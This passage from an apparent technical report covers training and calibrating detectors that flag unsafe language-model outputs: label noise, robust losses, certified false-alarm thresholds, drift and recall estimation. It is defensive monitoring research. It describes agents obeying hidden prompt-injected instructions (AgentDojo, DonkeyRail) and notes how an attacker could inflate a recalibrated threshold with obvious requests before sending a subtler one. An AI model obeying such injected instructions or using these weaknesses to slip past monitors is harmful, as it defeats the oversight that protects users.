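The example assumes that the safe training examples are correctly labelled and include the borderline type. If the same judge labelled both classes and always calls this type unsafe, none of the examples labelled safe are of this type. Flagging it then adds no measured false positives in training and still gains 20 points. The false positives appear only when the operator sets the threshold on correctly labelled safe traffic, where this type takes up half the budget.

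The resulting loss of true recall depends on the ROC curve. The hypothetical detector A from earlier sections, with recall f^0.05, catches 71% of unsafe outputs at a 0.1% false positive rate and 68% at 0.05%, so losing half the budget would lower its recall by only 2 or 3 points. A detector with a steeper curve would lose more. In either case, the detector would wrongly flag about 500 outputs of this type in every million, and the users who receive them would see false alarms constantly. The overall false positive rate would still be within budget, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

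Neither a larger training set with the same labelling error nor a better optimiser will stop the detector from flagging the mislabelled type. A detector that flags that type scores best on the noisy labels, so a model that fits those labels more closely will flag it more reliably.

The judge in *SARSteer* made errors of this kind. It labelled 43 safe outputs unsafe, and in all of them the model refused and then offered harmless related content. These outputs were 19% of the judge's positives, almost the share in the example. A detector trained on such labels could learn to flag the careful replies that a well-behaved model gives to dangerous questions. It is unknown how often such replies occur in ordinary traffic, and therefore how much of a false-positive budget they would use.

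Further evidence suggests that errors depend on content. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. The company paper *Protect* (2025) reports that many labels in its collection of public safety datasets came from keyword tagging rather than reading the whole text. Keyword errors cluster because they fall on harmless texts that contain the listed words. Errors in labels inherited from conversations probably cluster too, because the harmless replies in a conversation about explosives tend to share its vocabulary.

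### With limited data, the loss can focus on the wrong examples

Even random labelling errors can harm training when the loss puts most of its weight on a few examples. A safe output mislabelled as unsafe usually scores low, so it looks like a badly missed unsafe output. The squared hinge penalty grows with the square of how far the score falls short, so these apparent misses can dominate training.

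In the thirteen-output example from earlier sections, suppose the lowest-scoring of the three positives, at 0.40, is actually safe. It accounts for 53% of the partial AUC loss and 43% of the upward push on the positives. Scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1, and if this output scored −5, it would account for 96% of the loss and 79% of the push.

*Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization* (2020) analyses a similar case for a squared AUC loss. While the model is still poor, a mislabelled example moves the weights in the wrong direction. In the loss the paper proposes, the user chooses the margin by which positives must outscore negatives, instead of having it fixed at 1. A smaller margin shrinks the wrong updates but doesn't eliminate them.

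Two-way partial AUC makes the problem worse because it trains only on the lowest-scoring positives. If 20% of positives are mislabelled and they all score below the truly unsafe ones, they make up 40% of the positives in the loss at a recall floor of 50%, and 100% at a floor of 80%. One-way partial AUC keeps every positive in the loss, so the mislabelled share stays at 20%.

Hidden positives, which are unsafe examples labelled safe, cause the opposite problem because a good detector ranks them at the top of the examples labelled safe. TopPush is the most vulnerable because it trains against only the top one. If 1 in 10,000 of 28,600 examples labelled safe is really unsafe, the expected number of hidden positives is about three, and there is a 94% chance of at least one. If three hidden positives take the top places, TopPush trains against only a hidden positive. The three make up about a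 tenth of the safe-labelled examples in a partial AUC loss up to a 0.1% false-positive rate, and 1% of those in a loss up to 1%. Training on a wider range of false-positive rates than the budget, which earlier sections recommended for other reasons, therefore also dilutes hidden positives.

### Losses that cancel random errors

A loss is symmetric if its values for a gap d and for the opposite gap −d always add up to the same constant K. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(d)), is symmetric with K = 1. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that for such a loss

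noisy loss = (1 − a − b) × clean loss + K(a + b)/2.

This is the AUROC identity again, but for the smooth loss used in training. When a mislabelled safe output is paired with a correctly labelled one, both are random safe outputs, so either is equally likely to score higher. The symmetric loss therefore averages K/2 over these pairs whatever the model does. With the penalty (1 − d)², by contrast, the average is 1 plus twice the variance of the safe scores. Training can lower that average by squeezing the safe scores together, which doesn't help separate them from the unsafe ones.

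The guarantee holds for the full AUROC when label errors are random within each class. It doesn't carry over exactly to partial AUC, because the safe example in each pair comes from the top of the ranking and is no longer equally likely to score above or below a mislabelled positive. The loss on such a pair then depends on how far the top safe outputs score above the rest. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, which limits the resulting distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

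Bounded losses also give less weight to real misses. With the sigmoid loss, the gradient for a positive that scores 5 below a safe example is about 38 times smaller than for one that scores the same as the safe example. This protects the detector from mislabelled positives, but it also slows learning from an unsafe output in an unfamiliar style that the detector scores far too low.

Xie and colleagues tested this trade-off by sorting photographs into animals and other objects after corrupting the same share of labels in both classes. Their comparison included an ordinary hinge loss, a barrier hinge loss designed to be nearly symmetric, and their own method, the reversed partial AUC. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over ten runs.

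| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 20% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge | 92.8 | 88.2 | 85.4 | 76.4 |
| Barrier hinge | 88.5 | 88.2 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Reversed partial AUC | 93.6 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 76.5 |

Performance with the barrier hinge loss hardly changes as the noise doubles, as the theory predicts. But at 20% noise it is 4 to 7 points worse than with the ordinary hinge, and it does better only on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise. Since the measured error rates in safety datasets are mostly below 20%, this robustness may hurt performance more than it helps.

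Na found a smaller drop in performance on safety data. Generalised cross-entropy, a noise-resistant variant of the standard loss, had an F1 of 81.8 on the original labels, compared with 82.9 for ordinary cross-entropy. Label smoothing, which trains towards probabilities slightly short of 0 and 1, made no difference. Na didn't test either method with flipped labels. The detector's resistance to noise may come partly from training for only one pass through the data, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels.

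### Trimming the hardest examples

The reversed partial AUC drops the examples that a two-way partial AUC would concentrate on. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Score the training examples with the current model.
2. Set aside a chosen share of the lowest-scoring positives and a chosen share of the highest-scoring safe examples.
3. Update the model on pairs drawn from the remaining examples.

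Xie and colleagues proved that this method is the same as removing the examples with the largest losses, a common technique for noisy labels. The technique assumes that a partly trained model has higher loss on wrongly labelled examples than on correctly labelled ones. In their tests on photographs, the method beat the ordinary hinge loss by about a point at 20% label noise.

The method was designed for the full AUROC, and the half that trims safe examples is unsuitable for a small false-positive budget. Setting aside the highest-scoring 1% of safe examples would remove every safe example that matters at a 1% false positive rate. An operator could instead have someone check the highest-scoring safe examples by hand, then trim only the positives and keep a one-way partial AUC loss on the safe side. No published study appears to have tested this combination on unsafe outputs.

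Trimming the lowest-scoring positives can remove correct labels and keep wrong ones when the errors are all of one kind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 positives are mislabelled borderline outputs, and the model has already learned to score such outputs highly. Trimming the 200 lowest-scoring positives would then keep all 200 wrong labels and remove a quarter of the 800 truly unsafe outputs, probably including the most unusual ones.

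The operator also has to decide how much to trim, which the noisy data alone can't determine. Zhang and colleagues show that different error rates can produce exactly the same data. For example, the same data could come from many labelling errors, or from fewer errors and unsafe outputs that more often look like safe ones. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can tell these cases apart. The operator can instead estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of positives by hand. A sample of 200 would measure a 20% error rate to within about 5 or 6 percentage points.

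Xie and colleagues also apply trimming to group labels, where each example inherits its group's label, as when every reply inherits its conversation's label. On five small public datasets of molecules and images, trimming did better than methods built for group labels, such as training on a pooled score for each group. On one molecular dataset, its average AUROC was 96.0%, compared with 83.4% for a pooling method, although the standard deviations were 6 and 12 points. Conversations may be harder because their harmless replies share a subject with the unsafe one.

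### Correcting the labels

Of these remedies, only relabelling can remove errors of one kind, but it depends on the new labels being right where the old ones were wrong. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined samples from nine safety datasets and relabelled each one with three language models. It accepted a label only when all three models agreed on whether the text was unsafe and on the category of harm. They agreed on 20,133 samples, and human annotators decided the rest.

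Agreement between models is strong evidence only if the models make different mistakes. If each of three models wrongly calls 10% of safe outputs unsafe and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on only 0.1% of safe outputs. If they make the same mistakes, the figure could stay near 10%, and those outputs would never reach a human annotator. The filter removes independent errors well, but the errors that remain are likely to be shared, and shared errors are more dangerous when the false-positive budget is small.

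Checkers can also discard correct positives. HaloGuard's developers used a second model to verify that translated prompts were still harmful. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so they turned it off for Amharic and several other languages. With the check on, the detector would have had almost no harmful Amharic examples to learn from.

Training can also use the judge's confidence instead of reducing it to a yes or no. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) trains on unlabelled data and positives that each carry a probability of being positive. Its method can recover the best possible ranking even if those probabilities are distorted, as long as the distortion preserves their order. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the probabilities reduced the method's AUROC, but it often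 still beat a version that ignored them. Preserving the order is a demanding condition, which a judge violates if it is more confident that a harmless refusal is unsafe than that a subtle piece of dangerous advice is.

Human review is most useful when the choice of examples doesn't depend on the detector's predictions. Checking only the examples where the detector and the label disagree, as HaloGuard's developers did, finds scattered errors efficiently. But it will miss a mislabelled harmless type that the detector has learned to flag, because the detector and the label agree on those examples. Reviewing a random sample of all the positives avoids this problem, and the sample needn't be large. If one harmless type makes up 20% of the positives, a sample of 100 will contain about 20 examples of it, enough for a reviewer with the written policy to recognise the pattern. A type that makes up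 2% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 150, though a single example may look like an isolated mistake.

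## How is the threshold set, and does the budget hold on new traffic?

After training, the operator has to turn the false-alarm budget into a threshold. The obvious method is to score a calibration set, a sample of safe outputs kept out of training, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within the budget on that sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 safe outputs and a 1% budget, that allows ten false alarms and puts the threshold at the eleventh-highest score. But even if future safe outputs come from the same source, the true false positive rate has a 58% chance of being above 1%.

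The operator chooses the threshold to meet the budget on the sample, so it may exceed the budget on new traffic. If the sample happens to contain too few high-scoring safe outputs, the threshold will be too low. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tests this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a 5% budget. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-positive rate within 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

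In the 1,000-output example, one sample in 20 gives a threshold with a true false-positive rate above about 1.7%. Smaller budgets make the problem worse. With a 0.1% budget, the same sample allows only one false alarm, and the chance of exceeding the budget rises to 74%. The true rate then averages 0.2%, twice the budget.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Tong and colleagues' remedy is to place the threshold at a higher-ranked safe score, chosen so that the risk of exceeding the budget is small and known. Suppose there are m calibration outputs and the threshold is the r-th highest of their scores. The argument has four steps:

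1. For each safe output, let u be the share of all safe outputs that score higher. This is also the false positive rate the detector would have if that output's score were the threshold.
2. If no two outputs tie, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because 1% of safe outputs are in the top 1%, 2% are in the top 2%, and so on.
3. The false positive rate at the r-th highest score is therefore the r-th smallest of m random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution.
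4. That number exceeds α only if fewer than r of the m numbers fall below α. The count below α is binomial, so

Pr(FPR > α) = Σᵢ₌₀^(r−1) C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(m−i),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from m.

The operator picks an acceptable risk δ, often 5%, and uses the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. With 1,000 outputs and a 1% budget, the probability is 2.9% for r = 5 and 6.6% for r = 6. At δ = 5%, the threshold is therefore the fifth-highest score, which leaves four false alarms in the sample instead of the ten the budget would allow.

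The result holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, provided the calibration outputs are independent of each other, were not used in training, and come from the same distribution as the traffic the detector will screen. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the amount of training data affects how many positives the detector misses but not the guarantee on false alarms.

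Many language models give the same round score to many outputs, so the detector should flag only outputs that score strictly above the threshold. Ties then make the true false-positive rate lower than the bound, whereas flagging outputs equal to the threshold could break the guarantee. Gao found that his own threshold files wrongly flagged ties, but correcting this changed no decisions because no test score equalled a threshold.

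The strictest threshold the method offers is the highest safe score, r = 1. It exceeds the budget with probability (1 − α)^m, so a guarantee is possible only if

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For small budgets and δ = 5%, this is about 3/α. The table also gives the minimum for conformal risk control, a method described below that bounds only the average false positive rate.

| False-alarm budget | Safe outputs needed for 95% confidence | Safe outputs needed to bound the average |
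|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 1,999 |

(Tong and colleagues print two of their example minimums the wrong way round. Their formula gives 29 for a 10% budget at 95% confidence, and 45 for a 5% budget at 90% confidence.)

For a 1% budget at 95% confidence, the smallest usable calibration set has 299 safe outputs, and the true false positive rate then averages only a third of the budget. Larger calibration sets bring that average closer to 1%, as the next table shows.

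| Safe calibration outputs | False alarms allowed among them | Average true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% |
| 100,000 | 948 | 0.95% |

Leaving part of the budget unused lowers recall by an amount that depends on the ROC curve. The hypothetical detector A from earlier sections catches 79% of unsafe outputs at a false positive rate of 1% and 75% at 0.33%, so it loses only 4 percentage points. A detector whose recall rises steeply just below a false positive rate of 1% would lose far more.

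Tong and colleagues apply the same calculation to every possible threshold. For each one, they compute an upper limit on the false positive rate and use held-out positives to compute upper and lower limits on recall. These limits form a band around the ROC curve. If two detectors' bands don't overlap at a given budget, the operator can be confident that one is better there. On gene data from 498 tumour samples, Tong and colleagues could not confidently separate the bands for two of the three methods they tried across the whole range of budgets.

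### Bounding the average instead

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs about a third as much data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it to keep the expected value of a loss below a limit. For false alarms, it uses the largest r for which

r / (m + 1) ≤ α.

If a new safe output comes from the same distribution as the m calibration outputs, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of scoring above the r-th highest calibration output is therefore r/(m + 1), or slightly less if there are ties. The value r/(m + 1) is also the mean of the Beta distribution above. Conformal risk control keeps that mean within the budget, while Tong and colleagues' rule keeps the distribution's 95th percentile within the budget.

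With 1,000 safe outputs and a 1% budget, conformal risk control sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The false positive rate averages just under 1%, but the rate for any one threshold has a 46% chance of exceeding the budget. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expectation is taken over both the new output and the calibration data. The average therefore covers all the thresholds the operator might have obtained from different samples.

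The 95% guarantee is more useful to an operator who keeps one threshold for a year, because that operator gets only one of those thresholds. If an operator instead recalibrates every day on fresh data and cares about the year's total of false alarms, that total will be close to the average case, and the operator can use nearly the whole budget.

Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels that a medical-imaging model misses, and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, though some of the variation comes from the finite test set of 781 images.

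Their method also handles losses that aren't simply yes or no, such as the minutes of review a conversation triggers. The loss must never increase as the threshold becomes stricter, and they prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. An operator therefore can't use the method directly to guarantee precision, because a stricter threshold can remove correct flags and leave the false alarms.

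### What counts as one false alarm

Both guarantees apply to the unit the operator calibrates on. If a detector has ten independent chances to flag a safe task and a 5% false positive rate at each, it flags the task 40.1% of the time, rising to 64.2% with 20 chances. Gao also gives the limits when the chances aren't independent. For n chances at rate p, the false positive rate for the whole task can be anywhere from p, if the detector flags the same tasks at every chance, to np, if it flags no task more than once. The rate per reply therefore doesn't determine the rate per conversation, however many replies the operator measures.

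The operator can calibrate on whole conversations by taking the highest score in each safe conversation and applying the order-statistic rule to those maxima. A 1% budget then requires 299 independent safe conversations. At 20 replies each, that is 5,980 replies, about as many as a 0.05% budget per reply would require, but calibrating on conversations doesn't assume that replies within one are independent. The conversations need to resemble real ones in length, since a longer conversation gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

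*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods for monitoring a model as it writes. According to Gao, the monitor flags a whole output if any step crosses the threshold. The paper found that using one threshold for all steps was simple and effective, and didn't require calibration outputs that covered every length well. But scores may depend systematically on the step. If they tend to rise late in an output, a single threshold will be too strict at the start or too loose at the end. The paper leaves separate thresholds for each step to future work.

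### Four tests of certified thresholds

Gao tested whether thresholds with a 95% guarantee worked on new data in four settings. Only one, AgentDojo, is about a model's unsafe behaviour. In it, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result containing a hidden malicious instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. The monitors in the other three settings predict whether a prompt is high-stakes, whether a model will refuse a request, and whether a web agent's task will fail. For each setting, Gao built a text monitor, an activation probe, and a joint monitor that combines them. The table shows the joint monitor's results.

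| Setting | What the monitor looks for | Safe or negative calibration units | AUROC | FPR and recall, 5% budget | FPR and recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | High-stakes prompt | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| LASR | Coming refusal | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Agent obeys a hidden instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
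| ST-WebAgentBench | Coming task failure | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two settings, the false positive rate stayed within both budgets. Recall fell short of Gao's 80% minimum, although the joint monitors caught more than the text monitors did. At the 5% budget, the joint monitor's recall was higher than the text monitor's by 26 points on high-stakes prompts and 11 points on refusals. Using more of the refusal data for calibration didn't fix the shortfall, because too many negative examples scored as high as the positives.

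Gao also trained the refusal probe on partial AUC for false positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% budget lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. This is weak evidence because Gao had already seen the test results, but it fits the earlier finding that a narrow range of false positive rates leaves few examples to learn from.

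On AgentDojo, the agent tried each task ten times. A task counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged at least one unsafe attempt. The test had 75 tasks with safe attempts and 38 with unsafe ones, and 31 tasks had both.

One of Gao's secondary monitors, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. At the 10% threshold, it caught four, with no false alarms. The AUROC and recall aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while recall counts tasks with up to ten attempts. Still, the high AUROC would have misled an operator choosing a monitor for a 5% budget.

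AgentDojo was also the only setting where a certified threshold clearly exceeded its budget. At a 10% budget, the activation monitor raised false alarms on 18.7% of tasks, and the text and joint monitors on 20.0%. The activation threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should have given about four false alarms in 75 tasks but gave 14.

Bad luck in setting the threshold is unlikely to explain the 14 false alarms. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more would be 0.17%, according to a beta-binomial distribution that accounts for chance in both the threshold and the test sample. The test tasks very likely differed from the calibration tasks, even though they came from the same benchmark and the agent hadn't changed.

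The choice of unit also affected the results. When Gao recalibrated with only the first attempt at each task, the 10% thresholds produced false positive rates of 8.8% for the text monitor and 11.8% for the joint monitor. With three or five attempts, the rates were between 10.6% and 12.7%. With a single attempt, the text monitor's recall ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. There were so few unsafe cases that no single recall figure is strong evidence of how the monitor would perform in use.

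ST-WebAgentBench provided only 23 independent negative units for calibration, but a 95% guarantee requires 29 for a 10% false positive budget and 59 for a 5% budget. Gao therefore set the threshold to infinity and reported that the monitor abstained. The false positive rate was zero because the monitor could never raise an alarm. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores would have given 95% confidence only that the false positive rate was below about 12%.

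More calibration data would have fixed the problem on ST-WebAgentBench, but not the low recall on refusals or the shift on AgentDojo. The study can't show how often such failures occur. Both agent tests used one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered one kind of attack and had only 38 unsafe cases, just short of the 40 Gao had required in advance.

### New templates, many more false alarms

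A second test shows how quickly a threshold can fail when the safe traffic changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) studies DonkeyRail, a detector meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between email agents. The detector compares each reply with the records the agent has retrieved and flags replies that copy them too closely. Some harmless tasks also involve copying, such as quoting a record or reusing a template at a user's request.

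Xiao calibrated the detector on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which allowed at most three false alarms. It gave none, which implies the top four scores were tied. Xiao then tested the threshold on 192 new legitimate replies from each model. The tasks were of the same four broad types but used new request templates and record formats.

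| Replies | False alarms in calibration | False alarms on new templates and formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 (7.81%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 (35.94%) |

DonkeyRail's stricter, calibrated threshold also missed 18 of the 19 Luna replies that spread an instruction to two further agents. The default threshold caught 11 of them. Sol produced no such replies, so the test couldn't measure recall on Sol.

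The 192 calibration replies produced no false alarms, but they came from only 24 request templates, each used with eight records, and replies to the same template tend to score alike. If each template counts as one unit, this result supports only a false positive rate below about 12% at 95% confidence, compared with about 1.6% if all 192 replies were independent. The result for Luna is within the 12% limit, so too few independent templates might explain it. The result for Sol is three times that limit, which points to a real difference between the calibration and test replies.

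In an earlier experiment, Xiao used the same templates for calibration and testing, and the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms on the test replies. That suggests the new material caused the failure, but the templates and record formats changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The false positive rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Half of the test tasks were requests for quotation or template reuse, and these produced nearly all of the false alarms at the default threshold. Real email probably contains fewer such requests.

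One proposed fix is to train the detector on more varied safe examples. This is plausible, since training on one narrow kind of safe text doesn't teach a detector to score other kinds low, but the results in Mitra (2026), *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, are no longer evidence that it works. The paper reported in June that the fix cut false positive rates on unfamiliar safe prompts from 80–100% to 0–1%. In November, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code mean the paper's experimental results are not supported.

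### Recalibrating on recent traffic

If the score still separates safe from unsafe outputs, the operator can bring the false-positive rate back within budget by setting a new threshold on recent safe outputs, though this may lower recall. A later section covers a recalibration on WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of chatbot conversations. If new safe outputs score as high as unsafe ones, no threshold can separate them, and the detector needs retraining.

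Recent traffic has no labels, but nearly all of it is safe, so the threshold can be calibrated as if all of it were. The few unsafe outputs it contains make the threshold stricter than necessary. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guarantee on false positives still holds but recall falls. A later section examines this trade-off.

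Calibrating on unlabelled traffic is more dangerous when misuse surges, because it effectively fixes the flag rate. As more unsafe outputs arrive, the threshold rises and the detector catches a smaller share of them. An attacker could send many obvious requests to raise the threshold before sending a subtler one.

Checking only the highest-scoring outputs prevents most of this. With 10,000 calibration outputs and a 1% budget, the threshold is the 84th-highest safe score. Reviewers can read down from the highest score until they find 84 safe outputs, which in ordinary traffic means reading only slightly more than 84 outputs. Unsafe outputs further down hardly affect the threshold.

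Each recalibration also brings a new risk of setting a threshold that exceeds the budget. If that risk is 5% each time, an operator who recalibrates monthly on independent samples has up to a 46% chance of setting at least one such threshold in a year. For 95% confidence that all twelve thresholds stay within budget, the risk for each must be about 0.4%, which raises the minimum sample for a 1% budget from 299 safe outputs to 546. The operator should also recalibrate whenever the underlying model changes, because an update can shift a probe's scores even if users' requests stay the same.

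Some methods try to correct for a shift without a full new calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control to changes in the data distribution, and *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* addresses how to maximise recall under a false positive limit for medical risk predictions. Such corrections need information or assumptions about how the new data differ from the old. If an operator can collect a few thousand recent safe outputs, it is usually simpler to set the threshold again.

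### Budgets for separate groups

A detector can meet its overall false-positive budget and still flag much of one user group's safe traffic. If a language makes up 1% of safe traffic and the detector flags half of it, those false alarms use only half of a 1% budget. Gao found a milder case on AgentDojo. At the 5% budget, the text monitor's overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but its rate on tasks in the Slack workplace-chat environment was 14.3%. The Slack rate is very uncertain because it comes from two false alarms among 14 tasks, but those were the monitor's only false alarms in any environment.

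To guarantee a budget for each group, the operator needs enough safe examples from each one. A 1% budget for each of 20 languages requires at least 299 safe outputs per language, or 5,980 in total. For 95% confidence that all 20 thresholds hold at once, the operator needs 597 per language, or 11,940 in total. A language with 0.1% of the traffic would supply 299 outputs only in a random sample of about 299,000, so it is more efficient to sample each language separately.

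Separate thresholds can also weaken detection. A group whose safe outputs score high will get a higher threshold, and the detector may then miss unsafe outputs from that group. Attackers who can join the group, for example by writing in its language, can exploit the higher threshold. The operator should measure recall for each group before using separate thresholds, and improve the detector where recall falls too far.

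Operators may be able to adjust the scores instead. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, train a detector on safe data alone. It sorts texts into clusters and scores each text by how far it departs from its cluster's norm. Unsafe texts were concentrated in a few clusters, so the researchers rescaled the scores cluster by cluster, using labels for less than 1% of the data. They did this to improve detection rather than to equalise false alarms, but the same adjustment could make one threshold work better across different kinds of traffic. The operator would still have to check the false positive rate in each group.

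### Watching for drift

Between recalibrations, the flag rate is the easiest thing to monitor. It nearly equals the false positive rate when unsafe outputs are rare, so a rise in false alarms soon raises the number of flags. At a million outputs a day and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector raises about 10,000 flags a day. If outputs were independent, chance would move the daily count by only about 100, so a rise to 10,500 would stand out. But replies in the same conversation are related, and traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, so the operator should estimate the normal variation from past data.

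Reviewing a sample of flags can show whether false alarms or misuse have increased, which the flag rate alone can't. If misuse doubled the number of flags, about half of them would be correct, whereas almost none would be if the cause were a new kind of harmless traffic. A reviewer could tell which had happened within a few dozen flags, and could see what any new false alarms have in common. User complaints may reveal the same pattern. A later section covers the false alarms of one deployed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

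Small services need to allow for more uncertainty. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 safe scores and later checks 1,000 new safe outputs. The operator would expect five false alarms on average, but by the beta-binomial calculation that Gao used, 12 or more would occur about 4% of the time even if the traffic had not changed. A check of this size can therefore miss a doubling of the false positive rate, and detecting smaller changes reliably takes several thousand safe outputs.

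A falling flag rate can also signal a problem. After a model update, a probe may give lower scores to both safe and unsafe outputs. False alarms then fall well below the budget, but recall falls too. Recalibrating on safe outputs would lower the threshold, but the operator needs unsafe examples to learn whether unsafe outputs still score above it.

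## How can missed unsafe outputs be counted when they are rare?

An operator can measure false alarms from safe outputs, which are plentiful. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the unsafe outputs the detector missed, which are unlabelled and mixed in with everything else it didn't flag. If 1 output in 10,000 is unsafe, reviewers who label traffic at random must read about a million outputs to find 100 unsafe ones. The ten reviewers in the first section's example, who together review 600 outputs a day, would need more than four years.

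The alternatives are to label the outputs most likely to be unsafe, to infer the number of unsafe outputs from the flag rate, or to produce unsafe outputs deliberately. All three require fewer labels, but each can give a badly wrong estimate.

### What a few unsafe examples can show

If a detector catches x of n unsafe test outputs, the exact binomial interval gives the range of recall values reasonably compatible with that result. For 95% confidence, the lower end is the recall at which the detector would catch x or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the recall at which it would catch x or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

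| Unsafe outputs caught | 95% interval for recall | Random labels needed at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 100,000 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 1 million |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 10 million |

If a detector catches none of n unsafe outputs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its recall is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the recall R at which the probability of missing all n outputs, (1 − R)ⁿ, equals 5%. One of Gao's agent monitors caught none of 38 unsafe cases at its stricter threshold, so the upper limit on its recall there is 7.6%. At the looser threshold it caught four, which gives a two-sided interval of 2.9% to 24.8%.

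These intervals assume that the examples are independent and correctly labelled. The next section deals with wrong labels.

### Labelling by score

Checking the flagged outputs takes little work because there are few of them. In the first section's example, a detector with 80% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate flags 580 of a million outputs, and reviewers who read them all find 80 unsafe ones, or 0.008% of traffic. They still have to estimate how many of the 999,420 unflagged outputs are unsafe.

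Suppose the reviewers label 10,000 of those at random and find nothing unsafe. The zero-catch formula then gives an upper limit on missed unsafe outputs of 0.03% of traffic, so recall could be as low as 0.008/(0.008 + 0.03), or 21%. The detector actually misses only 20 outputs, and a sample of 10,000 would include none of them 82% of the time. To show that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers would need about 37,000 labels with no unsafe outputs. At the detector's actual recall of 80%, the chance of getting such a sample is less than 50%.

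Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels. The operator divides traffic into groups, or strata, by score and labels a random sample from each. If stratum h contains a share W_h of traffic, and x_h of its n_h labelled outputs are unsafe, then

estimated base rate = Σ W_h x_h/n_h,

and estimated recall is the part of this sum that comes from flagged strata, divided by the whole. In the table, the operator has split the unflagged outputs in two.

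| Stratum | Outputs | Labelled | Unsafe found | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 580 | 580 | 80 | 80 |
| Next highest scores | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 15 |
| Everything else | 989,420 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 80/95, or 84%. Finding three missed outputs took 2,000 labels in the middle stratum, whereas random labelling of unflagged traffic would have taken about 150,000. The zero in the last row is only an estimate, and the upper limit for that stratum is 296 unsafe outputs, which would lower recall to 20%. Stratifying therefore improves the estimate of recall much more than the guaranteed minimum.

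The standard rule gives each stratum a number of labels proportional to W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is its true unsafe share. If 15 of the 20 misses are in the middle stratum and 5 in the last, the last stratum should still get about 85% of the labels for unflagged outputs because it is so large. The operator doesn't know p_h and has to estimate it from a small pilot sample.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this method on 1.7 million news-site comments, 5.9% of them toxic. They used a keyword filter to stand in for a moderation system. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. To estimate how many it missed, they stratified the comments it hadn't flagged by a separate language model's scores. The best choices of strata and allocation needed up to half as many labels as random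 sampling.

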